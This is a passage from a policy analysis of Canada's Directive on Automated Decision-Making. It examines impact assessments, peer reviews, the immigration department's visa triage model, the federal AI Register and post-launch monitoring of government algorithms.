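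The criticism was fair for the form they read, but TBS has changed it since. The third review added questions about the reasons for automation and about people with disabilities, as the Government of Canada announced in 2023. The fourth review went further. In the 2025 questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to name the developer, describe the model and explain why they chose it. They must also:

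- say whether they have checked for proxies, meaning variables that could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race
- say whether they have compared the system's performance for different groups, and describe any differences
- estimate the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks
- explain how they know that the training data represent the people they serve.

A department that answers these questions carefully will give readers much of what Mehta and colleagues found missing. But no question requires an overall error rate. A department could include one when it describes its tests, or complete the form without it. That is a surprising omission for someone who wants to know whether a system is fit to decide benefit claims.

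In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a question about whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs outweighed its potential impacts, but the proposal was not adopted. The 2025 text has a question about effectiveness and many about impacts, but none that requires the department to compare them, so a department can finish the questionnaire without saying whether it thinks the system is worth the risk.

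### The case for a quick, uniform form

The questionnaire is a short form with fixed answers. An early design paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, explains that the designers chose an electronic survey over the text-heavy assessments governments had traditionally used. They wanted to make institutions better at judging the effects of automated systems, recommend suitable safeguards and give the public something to examine.

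A questionnaire suits the second aim particularly well. Fixed answers let a small team get a result early, when it can still easily change its plans. Every department uses the same questions and scale, so a benefits system and a visa system with the same answers get the same level. The score determines the safeguards, so a department can't choose them to suit its budget. If each department wrote an essay instead, somebody would have to read it and decide what rules should apply, and TBS had few people to do that.

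The form has become longer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version, had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes. An older description by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists 81 questions, 48 on risk and 33 on mitigation. By 2024 there were 85, and now there are 106, many with text boxes, so 35 minutes is no longer a realistic estimate for completing the form properly. The Secretariat recommends completing it with a team that includes specialists in the program, the data and the system's design.

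More writing doesn't guarantee a better assessment. Mehta and colleagues point to the environmental impact statements that US agencies have prepared since the 1970s for projects such as oil storage sites. These are long and detailed, but they often ended up justifying projects rather than holding agencies to account. Their main advantage was public comment, because agencies had to respond to everyone who wrote in. This can create a lot of work. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

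The Canadian process has no equivalent stage. The 2025 questionnaire has a question on whether the department consulted the clients the system will affect most. A department that didn't must explain why, but it loses just a few of the 10 consultation points and can still get the full 15% deduction.

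## Outside review before launch and the visa triage case

The directive requires peer review for systems at impact level II and above, and this review is the main check on the answers departments give about their own systems.

### How a peer review works

The *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), sets out the procedure. The department commissions the review, chooses the reviewer and pays any fee. The department and the reviewer sign an agreement on the scope, deadlines and security clearance. TBS suggests allowing one to three months. The review should come late enough for the reviewer to see something close to the finished system, but early enough for the team to fix any problems the reviewer finds.

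Reviewers can come from any level of government, a university, a civil society group such as a union, or a private firm. A department can also ask TBS for an advisory board. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, although the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. Level IV requires two experts, who must write separate reports. TBS strongly recommends more than one expert at lower levels too, because a review covers both technical and ethical questions and few people are expert in both.

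Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, and the department decides whether they matter. TBS counts payment for the review as a possible conflict but still allows it. It advises documenting the fee and, where possible, paying it to the reviewer's institution. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. A federal employee who has not worked on the project may do the review, preferably someone from another department, so an "external" review can take place without anyone from outside the federal government.

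The department gives the reviewer the AIA and a long list of supporting documents, including:

- the type of model, the alternatives considered and the performance results
- the source code and system design
- the origin and quality of the data
- the results of bias tests and the privacy and security assessments
- the instructions that staff will follow.

Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", and to the data if the review requires it. They don't have to reproduce the system's results. An expert who relies on the department's test results can notice a badly designed test but will have more trouble noticing one that the department ran or reported incorrectly.

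The reviewer starts by comparing the AIA with the documents and confirming the impact level. If the AIA needs correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. This is a useful safeguard against generous answers, because a team that dropped from level III to level II with one doubtful mitigation point would have to show an expert the evidence for it. The safeguard doesn't cover a team that dropped from level II to level I in the same way, because level I systems don't go to a reviewer.

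The review also covers ten other areas, including fairness, security and whether the system is ready for real use. The final report must name the reviewers and the version of the model, and separate major issues from minor ones. A major issue is a serious concern about the project's validity or quality, and often requires the department to make substantial changes before launch.

The department then writes a response and publishes the report in English and French on the Open Government Portal before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication, the department can instead publish a plain-language summary and explain why. The department writes that summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. TBS encourages departments to publish their responses too, but doesn't require them to.

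### Whether a reviewer can stop a launch

A reviewer can't stop a launch. The report and the response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, who considers them before the launch. The department may reject a recommendation as long as it gives a reason. At levels III and IV, the deputy head or the Treasury Board must also approve the system and could refuse because of a bad review. At level II, the official whose program wants the system decides whether to launch it.

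Reviewers also have to keep the process confidential, so an expert who thinks the published summary is too mild has little freedom to say so. Their influence comes mostly from publication, because an assistant deputy minister who launches a system despite a published major issue may have to defend that choice to journalists or a parliamentary committee, and many would rather fix the problem.

If reviewers had a veto, one expert who knows little about the program could hold up a service over a point that other experts dispute, and wouldn't have to answer for the delay. A smaller change would be to make departments publish their response to every major issue reviewers raise. Readers could then see which warnings an official had overruled, and why.

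### Gaps in the original rule

For the directive's first four years, departments could keep their peer reviews private. In the third review of the directive, Bitar and colleagues found that it did not require departments to release any information about a peer review or specify when one should take place, so a department could commission one after the system was already in use. Some departments had also published their AIAs after launch.

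Bitar and colleagues saw this as a missed opportunity, because project leads write the AIA themselves and the public would benefit from an outside opinion on it. They proposed requiring at least a published summary of the review, since reviewers sometimes sign non-disclosure agreements to see a company's code and some government systems are classified. The April 2023 amendments added this requirement, with the summary due before a system goes into production.

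Departments had no official instructions for carrying out a review until a guide came out in January 2025, almost six years after the directive took effect. A key source TBS names for the guide is *Peer Review for Automated Decision-Making Tools Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a 2020 report by Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar of the University of Ottawa. According to the university, the guide adopts many recommendations from the two professors' research lab, and six members of the lab discussed a draft in May 2024. Reviews done before the guide came out may differ a good deal in what they cover, and a short one doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer was careless.

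### How the visa triage system works

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident visas, which many foreigners need to visit Canada. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an article on the law firm site Meurrens on Immigration, traces the system to a 2017 pilot with online applications from China. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the department began using it for applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022, it updated its models for China and India and added one for all other countries.

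An application goes through these steps:

1. The model compares the application with a set of if-then rules. Officers wrote some of the rules, and machine learning produced others from past decisions.
2. If the application counts as routine, the model finds the applicant eligible. An example is an application from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
3. An officer checks whether a routine applicant is admissible, which includes security and criminal checks. The officer can overturn the finding of eligibility and makes the final decision.
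4. If the application isn't routine, the model sorts it by complexity, and an officer assesses everything, including eligibility.

The model can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department says the model sorts applications by complexity, whereas Meurrens on Immigration describes the early version as sorting them into low, medium and high risk. The difference matters because a complex file needs more time, but an officer told that a file is high-risk may look for reasons to refuse it.

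IRCC (2022) announced that the system had helped process more than a million applications since 2018 and that officers could assess routine files 87% faster with it. A second document, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), specifies that the 87% applies to the eligibility step. The average applicant's wait doesn't necessarily fall by as much, because every file still needs an admissibility check and many aren't routine.

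The department assessed the visa system because the system approves part of an application. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* marks the AIA for a separate tool that sorts study permit applications as "Not required", on the grounds that the tool neither makes nor recommends a decision. Officers wrote the tool's rules, and IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says the tool sorts files by complexity and the expertise they need. The "Not required" entry is hard to reconcile with the TBS scope guide, under which the directive covers sorting by complexity when the rules come from officials' own experience. The department also lists an AIA as in progress for a tool that gathers application data into one spreadsheet, a description that fits Chinook.

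### What the department reported in its AIA

IRCC published the AIA for the visa system on 21 January 2022, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its answer to a question in Parliament. Three days later it announced it was extending the system to all visa applications from abroad. Applicants from most countries could therefore have read the AIA at about the time the system began sorting their files. For applicants from China and India, the AIA came almost four years after the system's first use, though the directive exempts older systems until they change significantly.

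The result was impact level II, or moderate. Das and colleagues, who analysed the document, report that the department described processes for testing bias, correcting poor data, recording changes to the system and logging officers' overrides. It had consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. It also stated that officers wouldn't know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis of a file, so that the model wouldn't influence their judgment. Many of the supporting documents aren't public, so an outsider can learn that a bias test exists but can't see its results.

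IRCC expected "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, because the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility. It gave the same answer in a 2023 assessment of similar tools for work permits, which use only rules written by staff. In that assessment, the tools had a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. They got no deduction, so their current score was also 52, which put them at level II.

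In that assessment, the department answered "yes" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. It then chose "little to no impact" for all five questions about effects, which covered rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests, and the environment. It explained that the tools can only approve eligibility and therefore don't cause negative impacts themselves. That answer is about the software, but the questions are about the impacts of the decision, and a decision on a work permit can determine whether someone keeps a job. A peer reviewer who followed the 2025 guide would have good reason to question those answers, since they help set the impact level.

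A tool that can only approve people can still put some applicants at a disadvantage, though the argument that it does no harm is partly right. An officer still examines every application the model doesn't approve, and the automatic approvals may leave officers more time to do so. However, the applicants it passes over miss a faster route that others get. If the model passed over eligible people from one country more often than equally eligible people from another, it would be treating them unequally even though it didn't refuse anyone.

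### What the National Research Council found

The peer review that accompanies the AIA is older than the directive. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, wrote it in 2018. According to the Government of Canada record for the AIA, the review "does not cover all considerations related to the Directive". A copy of the record from April 2026 mentions no later review.

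The Council concentrated on how the department had built the model, a decision tree that classifies a case through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question or the final result. Das and colleagues report that the Council praised this method because people can follow it. The Council called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear" and thought that another analyst could reproduce the work because the documentation was good and the software was stable. The software, a statistics package called SPSS, was less flexible than the alternatives.

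It also examined how the department had trained and tested the model. Refusals were a fairly small share of past decisions, which can mislead a learning system. If officers had approved 90 of every 100 applications, a model that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about refusals. The department used under-sampling, which leaves out some approved cases during training so that refusals make up more of the data.

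The Council supported retraining the model every three months and recommended monitoring how its settings changed. It also recommended trying more complex types of model, such as neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The department kept the single decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. That seems reasonable for a system that affects visas, because lawyers and officers can read each rule in a simple tree and object to it, which they couldn't easily do with a neural network. If the department published a comparison of the models' accuracy, outsiders could judge how much accuracy it gave up, if any.

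The review is good evidence that competent people built the early model sensibly, but much weaker evidence about the system in use since January 2022. A review from 2018 almost certainly didn't cover the third model, which handles every country except China and India. If the department retrained the two older models every three months, it did so about a dozen times before updating them in 2022. The Council also couldn't have checked the answers in the AIA, which didn't yet exist, and it paid little attention to how officers make decisions. Under the 2025 guide, a reviewer would have to name the version of the model, confirm the impact level and look at the system shortly before launch.

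IRCC has published fuller reviews of newer systems. In late 2023, it launched a tool that helps process work permits for young people under the International Experience Canada program, and it posted a peer review and an analysis of the tool's effects on different groups. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the outside reviewers warned that officers might check admissibility less strictly if they knew the model had already approved an applicant's eligibility. They also wanted more clarity about monitoring after launch. The department responded by defining who was responsible for monitoring and selecting a random sample of applications for quality checks twice a week, and it made this response public.

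### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined whether the AIA and the Council's review helped the people whose applications the system handles. On 23 September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, the oldest from June 2021. They used a language model to convert each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then used clustering software to sort similar posts into 42 groups. Three groups were specifically about temporary resident visas, and the researchers read and coded those posts by hand. There were roughly 160 of them, about 5% of the collection.

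One group of posts was about refusals and how to avoid them. One user described a friend who had needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but his refusal letter cited insufficient finances, and the user asked whether that amount wasn't enough. Other users advised applicants to show that they owned property or had approved leave from an employer. A second group of posts compared waiting times, and a third discussed when and with whom to apply.

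From these posts and the official documents, Das and colleagues identified three gaps, which they call asymmetries.

**Epistemic asymmetry** is unequal knowledge of how the department decides. The Council could follow the decision tree, and the department described the process as easy to explain, but applicants never see the rules. They try to work out the thresholds from other people's bank balances and refusal letters. Applicants with common circumstances get more useful advice than those with unusual ones, because more people have applied in the same situation.

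**Jurisdictional asymmetry** means differences based on where people come from and where they apply. The official documents describe one process with uniform rules, while applicants asked whether their passport or a US visa would change how the department treated them. The AIA covered bias testing for gender but included little about nationality or wealth.

**Temporal-relational asymmetry** refers to how waiting affects people's lives and families. The department had refused one woman's visa applications for her parents and brother. She later became pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Even when the department considers a refusal reversible, the reversal may come too late to help someone in her position.

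IRCC keeps the rules secret on the grounds that publishing them would help people commit fraud. Das and colleagues similarly argue that applicants who think they know the criteria may present their information strategically or misrepresent it, which gives officers more to verify. But secrecy doesn't prevent this, because applicants trade theories about the criteria anyway, and honest people may follow bad advice.

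Explaining individual refusals, as the department already had to do for the work permit tools, would reveal less than publishing every rule. The transit passenger would have learned how the officer weighed his C$1,500 without learning how the model sorts other applicants.

### What the posts can't show

The study offers fairly convincing evidence that publishing an AIA and a technical review didn't give these applicants the information they were looking for, and that they asked each other instead. Even this finding applies only to people who post in a few online forums. Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative of public opinion, and note that they couldn't collect deleted posts. People who were refused or waited a long time probably also have more reason to post than those who got their visa quickly.

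The posts are not evidence that the model is inaccurate or biased. They couldn't be linked to applicants' files, so there is no way to tell whether the model had approved a person's eligibility, how it had sorted the application or whether it had made a mistake. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms. Officers wrote the refusals that applicants complained about, and a vague refusal letter would be just as frustrating if no software had been involved. The study doesn't compare these applicants with those from before 2018, or with a visa process that doesn't use a model, so it can't show how much of the confusion comes from automation.

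The same caution applies to waiting times. Das and colleagues argue that the system mostly speeds up cases that were already easy, while IRCC maintains that it frees officers to work on the difficult ones. Both could be true. Comparing waiting times for complex applications before and after the department introduced the model would help settle the question, if the comparison accounted for changes in staffing and the number of applications.

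Applicants who suspect that nationality matters are right in the limited sense that the department uses separate models for China, India and everyone else. The department states that all three work in the same way. To find out whether this disadvantages anyone, a researcher would need to compare how often each model approves similar applicants from different countries.

IRCC's account of its safeguards is more detailed than the AIA. Lawyers check the rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy staff compare them with TBS guidance, and officers and data analysts check whether they make sense for the program. The rules change only with the department's approval. Officers learn in training that if the model didn't approve an application, that doesn't mean they should refuse it. The department also sends a percentage of the model's automatic approvals to officers for a full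 review, to check whether the system is fair and works as intended.

That last safeguard is a real test, but it can miss two kinds of problem. It samples only applications that the model approved, so it can catch mistaken approvals but not eligible people left in the slower queue. It also judges the model against officers' decisions, and the model learned some of its rules from officers' past decisions. If those were unfair to a group, officers rechecking the model's results could repeat the same error. Checking for this would mean sampling the slower queue as well and comparing results by nationality. The department's 2022 description of the safeguard doesn't give the percentage of approvals rechecked or how often officers disagreed with the model.

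## How many assessments have been published and what they contain

Departments had published about 30 AIAs by November 2025, more than six years after the directive took effect. For a long time there were hardly any. An early, undated Research Money article, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, repeats a Globe and Mail report that there was only one, which the Treasury Board itself had submitted. This was probably the AIA for the online service that forwards access-to-information requests to the right institution. The Government of Canada record for that AIA has a publication date of 5 October 2018, six months before the directive took effect.

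In the third review, Bitar and colleagues counted five published AIAs. They probably counted before the end of 2022, because release dates on the portal show at least seven by then. A Canadian Press story of 11 April 2024, carried by CTV News as *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, gave the next count, 18. That August, Kaye put the number at 22. Three AIAs released between 16 and 25 April account for most of the increase.

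The Open Government Portal has records of at least eight more assessments from the 12 months to 12 November 2025. That makes at least 30 if departments withdrew none of the earlier ones.

| Date | Published AIAs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early, undated | 1 | Globe and Mail, as repeated by Research Money |
| Third review, probably by 2022 | 5 | Bitar and colleagues |
| 11 April 2024 | 18 | CTV News |
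| August 2024 | 22 | Kaye |
| 12 November 2025 | About 30 | Kaye's count plus later releases on the portal |

Departments now publish AIAs more often than they did in the first few years, probably in part because the April 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services. For example, the procurement department's AIA for an assistant to help clear a backlog of federal employees' pay cases is on the Open Government Portal with a release date of April 2024.

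### Two inventories of government AI

Thirty published assessments is few compared with the number of AI systems in the federal government. Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, spent two years compiling the TAG Register from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 automated tools, and federal agencies used about 95% of them, or roughly 288. Redden told the Canadian Press that her sources often didn't show when or why a department had introduced a tool, or whether it was still in use.

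The government released its own inventory, the AI Register, on 28 November 2025. It has 409 entries, which don't include AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) describes the listed systems as coming from 42 institutions and ranging from early research to tools that already support services.

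TBS compiled the register from information the government already had, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions (Government of Canada, 2025). Some entries are therefore incomplete. Some institutions also chose to report pilots, so a department's list may be long because it reported more of its pilots than others did.

Dividing 18 AIAs by 303 tools gives 6%, and dividing 30 by 409 gives 7%. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure from the TAG Register, where 4% of the 303 tools, or about 12, have a public government assessment. The difference between 12 and 18 may come from AIAs for systems that aren't on Redden's list, or from counts made on different dates.

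### Why the ratios are not compliance rates

The Canadian Press asked the government why it had so few AIAs compared with Redden's total. A spokesperson replied that the directive and the list of AIAs cover uses of AI "with direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal applications have no such impact. For example, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency scans a social network for sightings of invasive plants and insects, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses AI to find marine mammals in aerial and satellite images. Neither tool makes or supports an administrative decision, so neither needs an AIA.

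Treating 6% as a compliance rate would be misleading, partly because the TAG Register includes abandoned experiments, such as a Public Health Agency project that looked for warning signs of suicide on social media. It also includes a Canada Revenue Agency tool that predicts how a court would rule in a tax case, although that agency is exempt from the directive.

The AI Register has the same problem. Das and Tessono's team found that 44% of its systems (about 180) were in development and 39% (about 160) were in production. Only those in production could need a published AIA, and some of those predate the April 2020 cut-off. According to BetaKit's *Here are the 400+ ways Canada's government is currently using AI*, the oldest is a border agency tool from 1994 that searches for names across the agency's systems and flags high-risk travellers.

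Some assessed systems are also missing from the AI Register. Departments have to assess some systems that contain no AI, such as the immigration department's work permit tools, which use only rules written by staff. An AI inventory could reasonably omit these. The register may also lack systems that belong in it, since the government has more than 200 departments and agencies and only 42 institutions contributed.

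However, the government's reply doesn't show that departments have assessed every system that needs it. At the Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy, AI flags filings in which a debtor may have broken the rules, and analysts then evaluate them. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct can be an administrative decision, so the directive might well cover this tool. The TAG Register doesn't have enough information to determine whether it does, and the spokesperson's answer was about the whole list, not this tool specifically.

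Calculating a true compliance rate would require a complete list of automated systems, with or without AI, and, for each system, the answers to the five coverage questions, the date it went live and the date of its AIA, if it has one. Departments hold most of this information but don't publish it in one place.

The AI Register doesn't link systems to their AIAs. Scassa describes its 23 columns in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. Many are English and French versions of the same field. The columns include a system's purpose, users, vendor, status and data sources, and whether it uses personal information. She recommends adding links to AIAs and other public evaluations, or at least a note that an evaluation exists. TBS used AIAs to compile the register, so it could probably add the links for some systems without asking departments for anything new.

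TBS could get a useful estimate from a smaller exercise. It could pick 50 of the roughly 160 systems in production at random, have lawyers from outside the responsible departments apply the coverage test, and check how many of the covered systems have an AIA. The result would be much more informative than the 7% figure, though it would exclude systems missing from the register.

### What the AI Register leaves out

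Das and Tessono's team studied what the register tells the public about the systems it lists. Using all 409 entries, they counted systems by department, status, type of user and developer. They then coded the written descriptions with ADMAPS, a framework that divides government use of algorithms into the algorithm itself, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion that staff exercise. They looked at what the descriptions omitted as well as what they contained. One researcher did the first round of coding, and all four discussed and revised it. Two of the four, Das and Ahmed, also worked on the study of visa applicants' Reddit posts.

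The main numbers are:

- 86.3% of the systems are designed for government employees
- 21.4% use personal information, and 24.4% of entries don't specify their data practices
- departments built 43.3% of the systems themselves and external vendors supplied 38.1%, with Microsoft alone behind 46 systems.

The systems counted in the first figure can still affect the public, because the employees include border, benefit and immigration officers. The border agency's name-searching tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Travellers never use the tool, but an officer may treat them differently because of a match. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review matches or whether a match obliges them to act.

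Das and colleagues found this kind of omission throughout the register. The entries describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save, but rarely how staff learn to use it or when they should overrule it. Many entries also don't discuss errors. Those for pilots are the most candid, with words like "testing" and "exploring". An entry for software that checks identity documents for Social Insurance Number applications refers to what happens "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't discuss blurry images or new types of fraud. Other entries describe sorting or summarizing, tasks in which software regularly makes mistakes, without mentioning any limitations.

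The researchers argue from this that registers help determine what people can hold a government accountable for. If a register presents AI as reliable equipment, readers may not notice decisions they could contest. The researchers give the example of Chinook, which the public discusses a great deal but which doesn't appear in the register under that name. It may be listed under another description, but that wouldn't help an applicant who searches for it by that name.

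The evidence for the omissions is strong, because anyone can check the entries. But the researchers don't report how many entries fall into each group on uncertainty, and they chose not to calculate how often the coders agreed. They also didn't study how people read the register, so its effect on the public is a plausible guess. An entry that doesn't mention training isn't evidence that officers had none. TBS compiled the register from older documents and gave it no column for human oversight or error rates, so the format partly explains why departments' entries leave these subjects out.

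In a milestone in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada had promised that the register would also include how each model was trained, how the department measures success, and what it does about quality, bias, privacy and security. The 2025 version is an early one for gathering feedback. TBS consulted the public on it from January to March 2026, with a report on the results planned for that fall. Scassa suggests recording whether there is human oversight and at what point in the process. She also recommends making results easy to find, such as whether a system has reduced a backlog or led to complaints.

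The AIAs already include much of what the researchers missed, such as who makes the final decision and how the department tests its data.

### What departments have assessed

Kaye found that nearly half of the AIAs published by August 2024 came from IRCC, the immigration department. IRCC's share is similar in a sample of 24 AIAs from the portal's records, which includes most of those published later. Ten are from IRCC and four are from Employment and Social Development Canada. Veterans Affairs, the federal police and TBS have two each, and the border agency, the transport department, the Public Health Agency and the procurement department have one each.

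Most of the systems in the sample help to process applications or benefits, such as work permits, disability benefits and help with student loan repayments. The directive's designers had this kind of decision in mind, and it is the kind that a department with many similar files has the most to gain from automating. IRCC's large share may therefore mean only that it automates more decisions than other departments. Immigration lawyers also look for its AIAs and read them closely.

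Some of the other systems are quite different from a benefits tool:

- **Air cargo.** Transport Canada's system estimates the risk of cargo before an airline loads it onto a plane to Canada. Its Government of Canada record describes the aim as an extra layer of aviation security, and Kaye mentions explosive devices as one of the threats. Mistakes would mostly affect shippers and airlines, unless the system missed a dangerous package.
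- **Passport photos.** IRCC uses facial recognition to confirm applicants' identities and detect passport fraud. A false match could put an honest applicant under suspicion. The department released this AIA in August 2025, and the portal's keywords for it include peer review.
- **Police evidence.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police assessed Griffeye, a tool that helps classify images and videos of child sexual exploitation. The Open Government Portal record dates from March 2024. Sorting evidence isn't obviously an administrative decision, so the police may have gone further than the directive required.
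- **Hiring.** TBS assessed a proposed staffing pilot with a system called Knockri, according to a February 2024 record on the Open Government Portal. Here the office that maintains the questionnaire had to answer it.

These AIAs all use the same scale, but their scores are not fully comparable because a point for "high impact" can mean a delayed shipment in one and a lost job in another.

Most departments in the sample published a PDF and a JSON file, a structured format that software can process. The police released both of their AIAs only as PDFs, so researchers who want to compare the police's answers with other departments' would have to copy them out by hand or write extra software.

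### Impact levels

The portal's search listings don't show impact levels, and the AI Register has no column for them. To find out how many systems are at each level, a reader has to open the AIAs one by one.

The known cases are at the lower levels. IRCC's visa triage and work permit systems are at level II. Employment and Social Development Canada's tool for employment insurance recalculations scored 30 for raw impact and 29 for mitigation, which put it at level I, so it needed no peer review.

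The employment insurance tool uses a random forest, a type of machine learning, to find claims that a recalculation wouldn't change. IRCC's work permit tools use rules that staff wrote, yet their raw score was 52. Machine learning doesn't by itself put a system at a high level, which makes sense if a mistake would do little harm. But if the employment insurance model wrongly predicts that a recalculation would change nothing, someone's benefit could stay wrong. No outside expert had to review that model, although it is harder to inspect than the work permit rules, which did have to go to a reviewer.

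None of the studies and press reports on the published AIAs mentions a level IV system. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because no study or report tallied the levels, though a level IV system would probably have attracted attention because the Treasury Board has to approve it. The scoring formula makes level IV hard to reach, and departments may also abandon or redesign a project before it gets there. If the questionnaire leads them to do so, a count of published AIAs could not show that effect.

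### When departments publish and update

The portal's listings don't give launch dates, so a release date alone doesn't show whether a department published its AIA before launch. TBS described the Knockri pilot as "proposed", which suggests that the AIA came first. But IRCC was already using facial recognition on passport photos in 2021–22, at least three years before it released the AIA. The exemption for older systems may have allowed this, but people whose photos were checked in the meantime got no advance notice from the AIA.

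Updates are even harder to follow, although the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires them on a schedule. Of 23 AIA records with a modification date, ten are dated between 20 and 22 November 2024. So many departments are unlikely to have revised their assessments in the same three days. An unrelated Auditor General's report on waste management also has a modification date of 21 November, so a change to the portal itself probably produced these dates.

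Five other records have the same date for release and modification. Departments may have updated the remaining eight, though the change could be anything from a new assessment to a corrected typo. The border agency's AIA for Remote Reporting, a smartphone application with facial recognition, is one of the more promising cases. It was new in November 2024, and the Open Government Portal gives a modification date of February 2026. A short list of changes in each record would show whether the department had reconsidered any of its answers.

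### Who writes the better assessments

In March 2024, Kaye interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, the two TBS officials who had worked with Bitar on the third review. Deshaies acknowledged that the AIAs varied in quality but thought they had improved over the previous five years. At first, IT units often completed them, and he thought computer specialists without a background in law, human rights or social effects might be poorly equipped to do this alone. Both officials recommended teams that also include lawyers and people who know the program, and Hall said this approach had improved IRCC's assessments.

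They offered no figures, and they were judging a process they helped to run. Still, the form makes their view believable. An engineer can say where the training data came from, but may have to guess how long the effects of a refused permit could last or what a client could do about it. If the engineer underestimates the impact, the system may get fewer safeguards.

Deshaies also said that AIAs tend to be more robust when departments work with his team, which holds monthly virtual meetings to answer questions and comment on drafts. Participation is voluntary, and the departments that take part may be the ones that would have written careful AIAs anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the help adds.

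William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that IRCC's AIAs are the main public source about the automated systems that affect his clients, although he has criticized the process. He was surprised when the department also published its Gender-based Analysis Plus for the tool that handles youth work permits. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, mostly without success. From this one, they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorizes applicants.

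A lawyer can use those details, for example to explain to a client why an application is taking longer than a friend's. They came from a supporting document, which suggests that publishing more such documents could help applicants as much as adding questions to the form. Tao hoped the department would continue to become more open. Gender-based Analysis Plus is now among the portal's keywords for at least four of IRCC's AIAs, including the one for facial recognition.

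## Who checks compliance and what happens after launch

A department finishes its AIA before the system has handled any real cases, so the assessment is largely a forecast. After launch, the directive requires the department to monitor the system's outcomes, keep the AIA up to date and publish information on how well the system works.

### Monitoring and updates

In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to develop processes for monitoring outcomes "on a scheduled basis", to catch unintended results and check that the system still complies with the law and the directive. The 2024 draft added unfair outcomes and human rights obligations to these checks. Neither text specifies how often a department must check, what it must measure or how many errors are too many. Departments don't have to publish what they find.

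Suppose a department trains a model on benefit applications from people with regular jobs. Two years later, a recession brings in thousands of self-employed applicants, and the model starts to assess their applications incorrectly. The department hasn't modified anything, so it may see no reason to redo the AIA. Monitoring could reveal the problem only if somebody compares the results for self-employed applicants with those for everyone else.

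Departments also decide how often to review their AIAs. In its instructions for the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that it is hard to anticipate every risk during development. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at level III or IV, affect many clients, or operate in a quickly changing environment. These are only suggestions, so a department with a small level II system could choose a long interval without breaking any rule.

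A significant modification requires a new AIA. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department may also have to update its privacy and security assessments, its legal advice and its Gender-based Analysis Plus. Routine retraining doesn't count as a significant modification, so a model can change gradually without a new AIA. The National Research Council supported retraining the immigration department's visa model every three months. At that rate, eight small changes over two years could add up to a rather different model, even if none was significant by itself.

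The directive's record-keeping rules would help anyone investigating a mistake. Under the 2023 text, departments had to document the system's decisions and keep every released version of any proprietary software in it. An investigator could use these to find out which version handled a particular application and possibly run the application through it again.

Outsiders may have lost another source of information. The 2023 text required departments to release source code that the government owned, unless the code processed highly classified data or access-to-information law allowed them to withhold it. In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed dropping this requirement because the government no longer had to release its other code. Dropping it would make the rules more consistent, but code that helps decide who gets a benefit deserves more scrutiny than code that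 runs a room-booking system.

### Publishing whether the system works

Departments must publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets the program's objectives. This could be the most useful duty after launch, because it would let people compare a department's predictions with what happened.

The 2023 wording is very loose, however. It gives no deadline or frequency and doesn't require an error rate. If a program's objective is to process applications faster, a department could publish only the time saved. The immigration department reported that its visa system let officers assess routine files 87% faster, but that figure doesn't show how often the system approved someone it shouldn't have or left an eligible person in the slower queue.

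Departments also had little help deciding what to publish. The directive had been in effect for more than five years by the consultations of winter 2024–25, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wiki page for public servants, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming".

There seems to be no public count of the departments that have published such data. The AI Register has no column for results, so a reader who wants to know whether a system has worked has to search for it by name. If the search finds nothing, the reader may not be able to tell whether the department published nothing or put the information somewhere obscure.

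### From persuasion to financial penalties

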